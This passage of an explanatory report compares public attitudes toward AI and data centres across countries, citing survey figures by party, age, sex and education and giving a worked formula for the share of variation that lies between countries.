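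Public First attributes much of the American difference to Democrats. Its August poll for ITIF fits this explanation, since 46% of people planning to vote Republican supported data centres for training AI, compared with 29% of those planning to vote Democratic. Republican voters may therefore be friendlier to data centres than the average European, though the two polls asked different questions.

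Americans may also have less to gain from a new data centre, because their country already has so many. People whose country stores its data abroad have a reason to want one that Americans lack. Conjointly, a survey company, asked supporters of data centres in Australia and the United States for their reasons. Keeping data onshore was the most common reason among Australians (65%) but not among Americans (49%), who most often mentioned local jobs and investment. The samples were small (298 and 245), but the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

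Views on AI's environmental costs also vary by country. Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' 2026 survey, 49% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed those costs and 39% disagreed. Disagreement was more common in English-speaking countries and western Europe.

### Do data centres make a country hostile?

The United States has the most data centres and the least support for building more, but this is weak evidence that living with data centres turns people against them, because the comparison rests mainly on one country. Countries with more data centres are generally richer and also differ in internet use, news and politics, and any of these differences could affect opinion. With only 15 countries, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be convincing, and researchers couldn't hold several of these differences constant at once.

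Ireland would be a better test because it is a small country where data centres use a large share of the electricity, so most people live with some of the consequences. Neither Public First's survey of 15 countries nor Pew's survey of 25 included it. Virginia is the nearest American equivalent, and Virginians are no more opposed than other Americans.

Even a strong correlation between countries wouldn't show what people near a data centre think, because a pattern across countries can be the reverse of the pattern among people within them. For example, Gallup found more fear of AI in wealthy countries with many daily users, but in the United States the people who use AI most are the least hostile to it. Similarly, support for data centres could be low in countries that have many of them even if people living near one felt no differently from anyone else, which is what Pew found in the United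 States.

Most differences of opinion about AI are between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues estimated that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. In the kind of statistical model they used, the usual formula is

share between countries = s² ÷ (s² + 3.29)

where s is the typical distance of a country from the average, measured on the model's scale (the logarithm of the odds that a person is worried), and 3.29 is the variation the model assumes among individuals. A share of 6% gives an s of about 0.46. If the average country has 60% of people worried about jobs, a typical country then lies somewhere between about 49% and 70%. The American figure of 68% is within that range. Countries can therefore differ by 20 points while nationality remains a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

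### Young people, women and graduates abroad

In most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was smallest in the United States.

| Mainly concerned, 2025 | Under 35 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 48% | 54% |
| Australia | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Italy | 34% | 41% | 58% |
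| Brazil | 32% | 52% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Greece | 18% | 45% | 59% |
| Japan | 14% | 16% | 38% |

Americans aged 50 and over were less worried about AI than Greeks, Brazilians, Italians and Australians of that age. Americans under 35 were the most worried young adults in any country for which Pew published an age gap. The high American average is therefore largely due to young adults, whose concern rose again the following year.

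The American gaps between the sexes and between education levels are more typical. In several countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI, and in about half of them, people with less education were more likely to be concerned than people with more.

Britain follows the usual pattern closely. In 2025, 47% of British women and 32% of British men were mainly concerned about AI, and worry rose with age. *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons in Ipsos' 2026 survey said products that use AI made them nervous, and 29% said such products excited them. The 32-country average for nervousness was 50%. Yet a smaller share of Britons than Americans were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, so many nervous Britons probably have mixed feelings. British researchers found that education made no clear difference once they held AI use constant.

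Australia comes closest to the United States. Young Australians are nearly as worried about AI as young Americans, although Australians trust their government to regulate it far more than Americans trust theirs. AI is not a leading issue in Australia, however. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that 68% of 2,010 Australian adults surveyed in January 2026 said AI was important to them personally, compared with 87% for digital privacy and 83% for the future of employment.

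It is harder to say whether occupation matters abroad. Pew broke down its international results by age, sex, education and internet use, but not by job. People who are online almost constantly were more excited about AI than others, which fits programmers' favourable views of AI in Stack Overflow's worldwide survey. Most research on smaller groups is about Americans. Of the 251 studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 28% covered the United States and about 10% compared several countries.
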